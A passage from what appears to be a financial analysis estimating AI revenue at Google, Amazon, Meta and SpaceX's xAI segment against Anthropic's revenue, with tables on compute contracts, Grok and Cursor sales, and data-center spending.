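Google's AI revenue is much larger if it includes advertising that relies on AI. Google also uses AI to decide which advertisements to show and how much to bid for them. In April, Alphabet said that more than 30% of its customers' search spending went through campaigns that use such tools. Thirty percent of that quarter's search revenue is about $18 billion, more than Anthropic's total revenue in its latest quarter. Most of that is not really new revenue, however, because businesses were already spending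 heavily on search advertising before these tools existed.

### Google's dealings with Anthropic

Google supplies Anthropic with chips and computing, resells Claude through Google Cloud, owns part of Anthropic and competes with it through Gemini. Some of Google's AI revenue therefore depends on how well a rival's model sells. Suppose a business pays $100 for Claude through Google Cloud, Google keeps $20, and Anthropic spends $50 of its $80 on Google's computing. Google would report $70 of revenue if it counted only its $20 share of the sale rather than the full $100.

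According to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026), Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic before Anthropic's share sale in November, and a contract caps Google's stake at 15%. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion due immediately and the rest if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Anthropic can spend this money on Google's computing services, much as OpenAI can spend Microsoft's investment on Azure.

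It is less clear how much Anthropic buys from Google. In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, an expansion it valued at tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft publishes its yearly revenue from OpenAI, but Pichai gave no such figure for Anthropic in his April or July remarks. Alphabet reports Google Cloud's revenue as a single total for all customers.

Anthropic's accounts give a loose upper limit on its share of Google Cloud's revenue. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion in July to September, equal to 57% of Google Cloud's revenue for the same months. Those expenses also included salaries, marketing and computing from Amazon and other suppliers, so Anthropic's share must have been well below 57%. The limit does not cover any TPU systems Anthropic bought outright, because a company spreads the cost of such equipment over several years.

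Google Cloud's backlog rose from $240 billion to $462 billion in the first three months of 2026, far more than in any other recent quarter. Ashkenazi attributed the increase to demand for AI from businesses and to the inclusion of TPU hardware sales for the first time. An increase this large probably required at least one very large contract, and Anthropic is an obvious candidate. But Ashkenazi didn't attribute the increase to particular customers, so Anthropic's share of the backlog is uncertain.

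### A rough range for Google's AI sales

Google Cloud's growth is the best starting point for estimating Google's AI revenue. Its quarterly revenue rose from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion in a year, and Pichai called AI the main reason.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the $15.6 billion increase | 50%, or $7.8 billion | 80%, or $12.4 billion |
| AI's share of the $15.2 billion a year earlier | None | 25%, or $3.8 billion |
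| AI sales in July to September 2026 | $7.8 billion | $16.2 billion |
| The same multiplied by four | $31 billion | $65 billion |

The low estimate assumes that "main reason" means at least half of the growth, a natural but uncertain reading. It also assumes that Google Cloud had no AI revenue in 2025, which is clearly wrong and makes the estimate too low. The high estimate leaves a fifth of the increase for Workspace, security and ordinary computing, which all grew too. The 25% figure for a year earlier is a guess.

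This range includes hosting revenue, TPU systems and Google's income from Anthropic, so it is more comparable to Microsoft's AI run rate than to OpenAI's revenue. It excludes consumer subscriptions and search advertising.

Alphabet's figures for January to March allow a narrower estimate, for products built on Google's own models. Google Cloud's revenue was about $7.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Ashkenazi attributed the growth to AI products, AI infrastructure, ordinary cloud computing and Workspace, and said that AI products contributed the most. As the largest of the four, AI products must have contributed at least a quarter of the growth, or about $1.9 billion. If they contributed no more than half, they added at most about $3.9 billion.

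Revenue from products built on Google's models had grown almost ninefold in that year, so about eight-ninths of it was new. If these are the same products Ashkenazi meant, an increase of $1.9 billion to $3.9 billion implies total sales of about $2.2 billion to $4.3 billion for the quarter, or $9 billion to $17 billion a year. The number of tokens customers process has since doubled. If revenue also doubled, it would have been $17 billion to $35 billion a year by the autumn.

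That would require an average price of about $1 to $2 per million tokens if customers paid only by the token. Any revenue from seat subscriptions would lower the price needed. The estimate would also be lower if token prices have fallen since the spring. The category may include more than Google's own models, because Google Cloud also sells Claude and other companies' models.

Alphabet has published the growth rate of these products, so a dollar figure for any one quarter would remove most of the guesswork in estimating their revenue. Separating Google's hosting revenue from its model revenue would also require knowing how much Anthropic pays Google.

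### Amazon and Meta

Unlike Google, Amazon has stated a run rate for AI in its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). That figure was above $15 billion in early 2026 and leaves out AI in Amazon's online shops, advertising business and Alexa assistant. It is best compared with Microsoft's $37 billion from April rather than with figures from the autumn, because AI sales at the other large cloud companies had grown considerably by then.

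Amazon's AI revenue also depends partly on Anthropic, which trains and runs models on Amazon's chips and sells Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. That averages $10 billion a year, or two-thirds of a $15 billion run rate, but Anthropic may well spend less at first and more later. Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic by June and could invest up to $20 billion more.

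Changes in the value of that investment can exceed Amazon's AI sales. From January to March, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holdings, more than a full year of AI sales at the $15 billion annual pace.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses AI mainly to choose what people see and to target ads. Its AI revenue is therefore as hard to separate from its ad revenue as Google's is in search.

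## How much do xAI, Mistral and other smaller developers earn?

SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI, had revenue of $7.56 billion from July to September 2026. About half of that probably came from Anthropic, which rents computing power from SpaceX. The rest came from advertising on the social network X, the coding tool Cursor, subscriptions to X and to xAI's Grok chatbot, and other computing contracts.

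The figures below cover only xAI. They leave out Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, as well as Zhipu and MiniMax, two publicly traded Chinese developers that publish audited accounts.

### xAI before the computing contracts

xAI merged with X, formerly Twitter, in 2025. SpaceX announced on February 2, 2026, that it was buying the combined company, according to PitchBook (2026), and began selling its own shares to the public in June. xAI no longer has separate results. They are part of SpaceX's AI segment, which the company now calls Super Intelligence.

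The segment had revenue of $3.20 billion and an operating loss of $6.36 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX's amended prospectus for the share sale (*S-1/A#2*). In 2024, it had revenue of $2.62 billion and a loss of $1.56 billion, according to the TechCrunch article *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Revenue grew by 22% between the two years, while the loss roughly quadrupled.

The same article attributes $465 million to "AI solutions and infrastructure revenue", including $365 million from X and Grok subscriptions, and another $116 million to advertising. These must be increases over 2024, although they look like totals for 2025, because the $465 million and $116 million add up to exactly how much the segment's revenue rose, $581 million. Total subscription revenue for 2025 was therefore higher than $365 million, unless X and Grok had no paying subscribers the year before.

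Much of what news stories call xAI's revenue came from advertising on X. Advertising brought in $538 million in July to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX's AI segment had $813 million in revenue in the same quarter of 2025. If advertising brought in about as much then, it made up about two-thirds of that total, leaving about $275 million for Grok, X subscriptions and data licensing combined.

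### Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while the capacity was being set up. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX disclosed the contract in its prospectus and that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider. The contract covers capacity in two data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, according to a prospectus passage quoted in *SpaceX S-1*, a forum thread started by cachecow.

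July was the first month at the full price, so Anthropic should have paid $3.75 billion for July to September. If SpaceX recorded each month's fee as revenue for that month, its AI revenue for the quarter divides as follows:

| Source of revenue | Amount | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.75 billion | 50% | Three months at the contract price |
| Advertising | $0.54 billion | 7% | Reported by SpaceX |
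| Everything else | $3.27 billion | 43% | Remainder |

These payments sharply increased the segment's revenue, which was $818 million in January to March. It rose to $2.56 billion in April to June, including $1.6 billion from new computing contracts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the segment's revenue nearly tripled in the following quarter and overtook revenue from SpaceX's satellite internet business, which is mostly Starlink.

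Most of that growth is hosting revenue, so it is a poor measure of demand for Grok, and some of the same money already appears in Anthropic's revenue. The $3.75 billion is about 22% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

The contract shows that a leading developer will pay a high price for SpaceX's data centers, and Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* says it proves they are valuable whether or not Grok succeeds. But the contract also ties half of the segment's revenue to one customer, which competes with Grok and could build or rent computing capacity elsewhere once the contract ends.

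It is unclear how firmly Anthropic is committed to the full term. Bloomberg calculated that the contract would bring in nearly $45 billion if it runs until May 2029, but the computing contracts SpaceX signed from April to June carried only $14.1 billion in contracted sales. This may be because Anthropic can leave early and SpaceX counts only the payments it is certain to receive.

Google has also reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. That would add almost nothing to the segment's revenue in July to September 2026, but nearly $2.8 billion in the following quarter. Anthropic and Google would together be paying about $6.5 billion a quarter, or 86% of what the whole segment earned in July to September.

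Both are technology companies that hope to earn the money back from their own customers. Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argues that the AI investment boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology industry to pay for AI. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX's quarterly filing does not show which industries its computing customers are in or how much AI revenue comes from outside the technology industry.

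### How much comes from Grok and Cursor?

The $3.27 billion left after Anthropic's payments and advertising includes revenue from Grok, Cursor, X subscriptions, data licensing and any other computing customers. SpaceX reports these sales together with Anthropic's payments in a single $7.02 billion line called "solutions and infrastructure".

Grok's part can be roughly estimated from the previous quarter, April to June, when SpaceX did not yet own Cursor. Excluding the new computing contracts, the segment's revenue that quarter was about $960 million, roughly 30% more than a year earlier. If advertising brought in about as much as it did in the summer, the other $420 million came from X and Grok subscriptions, paid use of Grok models and data licensing. Grok therefore probably earned less than $420 million in the quarter, an annual rate of less than $1.7 billion.

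Even a full list of subscriptions might not show how much Grok earns, because some X subscriptions include Grok and their revenue covers both products. SpaceX describes Grok as deeply integrated with X, and the growth figures for 2025 combine subscriptions to the two.

If the $420 million was unchanged in the July to September quarter, about $2.85 billion of that quarter's revenue came from Cursor, computing customers other than Anthropic, and growth in Grok. SpaceX attributed the segment's growth over the year mainly to new computing contracts, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok.

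SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion and expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter. Cursor's sales count as SpaceX revenue only from the day the purchase closes. Each $1 billion of Cursor's annual sales would add $250 million to SpaceX's revenue in a full quarter and less in a partial one.

Adding Cursor also makes the segment's growth look faster than it was. If a programmer was paying $20 a month for Cursor in June and still pays the same after the purchase, that $20 appears in SpaceX's accounts as new revenue.

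### xAI's revenue as a share of Anthropic's

The comparison with Anthropic depends heavily on which of SpaceX's sales count.

| Period and sales included | SpaceX | Anthropic | SpaceX as a share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025, whole AI segment | $0.81 billion | $1.38 billion | 59% |
| April–June 2026, whole AI segment | $2.56 billion | $11.56 billion | 22% |
| April–June 2026, without new computing contracts | $0.96 billion | $11.56 billion | 8% |
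| July–September 2026, whole AI segment | $7.56 billion | $16.96 billion | 45% |
| July–September 2026, without Anthropic's payments | $3.81 billion | $16.96 billion | 22% |
| July–September 2026, without Anthropic's payments or advertising | $3.27 billion | $16.96 billion | 19% |

Half of the SpaceX segment's latest revenue is Anthropic's spending, and an unknown part of the rest comes from Cursor. If all of that revenue is counted, SpaceX seems to have reversed much of the previous year's decline in its revenue relative to Anthropic's.

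The closest comparison between Grok's revenue and Anthropic's is for April to June 2026, when subscriptions, paid model use and data licensing brought in an estimated $420 million. Even if all of that came from Grok, it would be less than 4% of Anthropic's revenue for those months.

### Spending on data centers

SpaceX's AI business spends far more than it earns, but its operating loss includes only part of that gap. A company pays for equipment early but spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. If it buys $5 million of chips that should last five years, its capital spending is $5 million in the first year, but its operating expenses rise by only about $1 million a year.

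Cash burn therefore has to be estimated separately. A rough estimate is adjusted EBITDA minus capital spending. Adjusted EBITDA is a measure of profit that excludes interest, taxes, the yearly cost of equipment bought earlier and some other expenses.

| SpaceX's AI segment | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Operating loss | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
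| Adjusted EBITDA | −$1.2 billion | −$0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Capital spending | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Estimated cash burn | $14.0 billion | $8.3 billion | $14.7 billion |

The capital spending figure for April to June comes from ICTbusiness' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe*, and the adjusted EBITDA for that quarter comes from SiliconANGLE. The estimate excludes interest, taxes and the timing of payments, so actual cash burn may differ substantially.

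TechCrunch's headline uses "burned" for xAI's $6.4 billion operating loss in 2025. By this estimate, cash burn was more than twice as high.

Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the operating loss halved because Anthropic began paying for computing, but estimated cash burn rose by more than three-quarters because SpaceX was building data centers faster.

SpaceX's AI segment was probably close to breaking even at the operating level in July to September. SpaceX had an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from satellite internet, leaving about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets combined. Over the year, the AI segment's revenue rose by $6.7 billion and its costs rose by $4.6 billion, an improvement of about $2.1 billion. Its average quarterly loss in 2025 was $1.6 billion, so this improvement would produce a small profit.

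Capital spending on AI was still $16.4 billion in that quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue. For the first nine months of 2026, it was about $40 billion, compared with revenue of $10.9 billion.

SpaceX's AI segment had $20.5 billion of capital spending from the start of 2025 to March 2026, equal to more than 16 months of Anthropic's payments before SpaceX pays for electricity or staff. This is hard to reconcile with Morningstar's argument that SpaceX recovers its spending on AI infrastructure in less than a month. Morningstar bases the argument on Anthropic's monthly payment and a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which PitchBook found in an earlier draft of the prospectus. Some of the $20.5 billion built capacity for Grok and other customers, but the $2.7 million probably also leaves out a large part of the cost, perhaps the AI chips themselves.

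SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expects the whole company's capital spending to reach $35 billion to $40 billion in October to December, up from $19.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026). That would bring the 2026 total to between $83 billion and $88 billion, well above the forecasts of roughly $70 billion that Gerut cited on the day of the results. AI accounted for 84% of capital spending in July to September. If that share holds, SpaceX will spend $29 billion to $34 billion on AI in the final quarter, around three times what its AI segment earned in the first nine months of the year.
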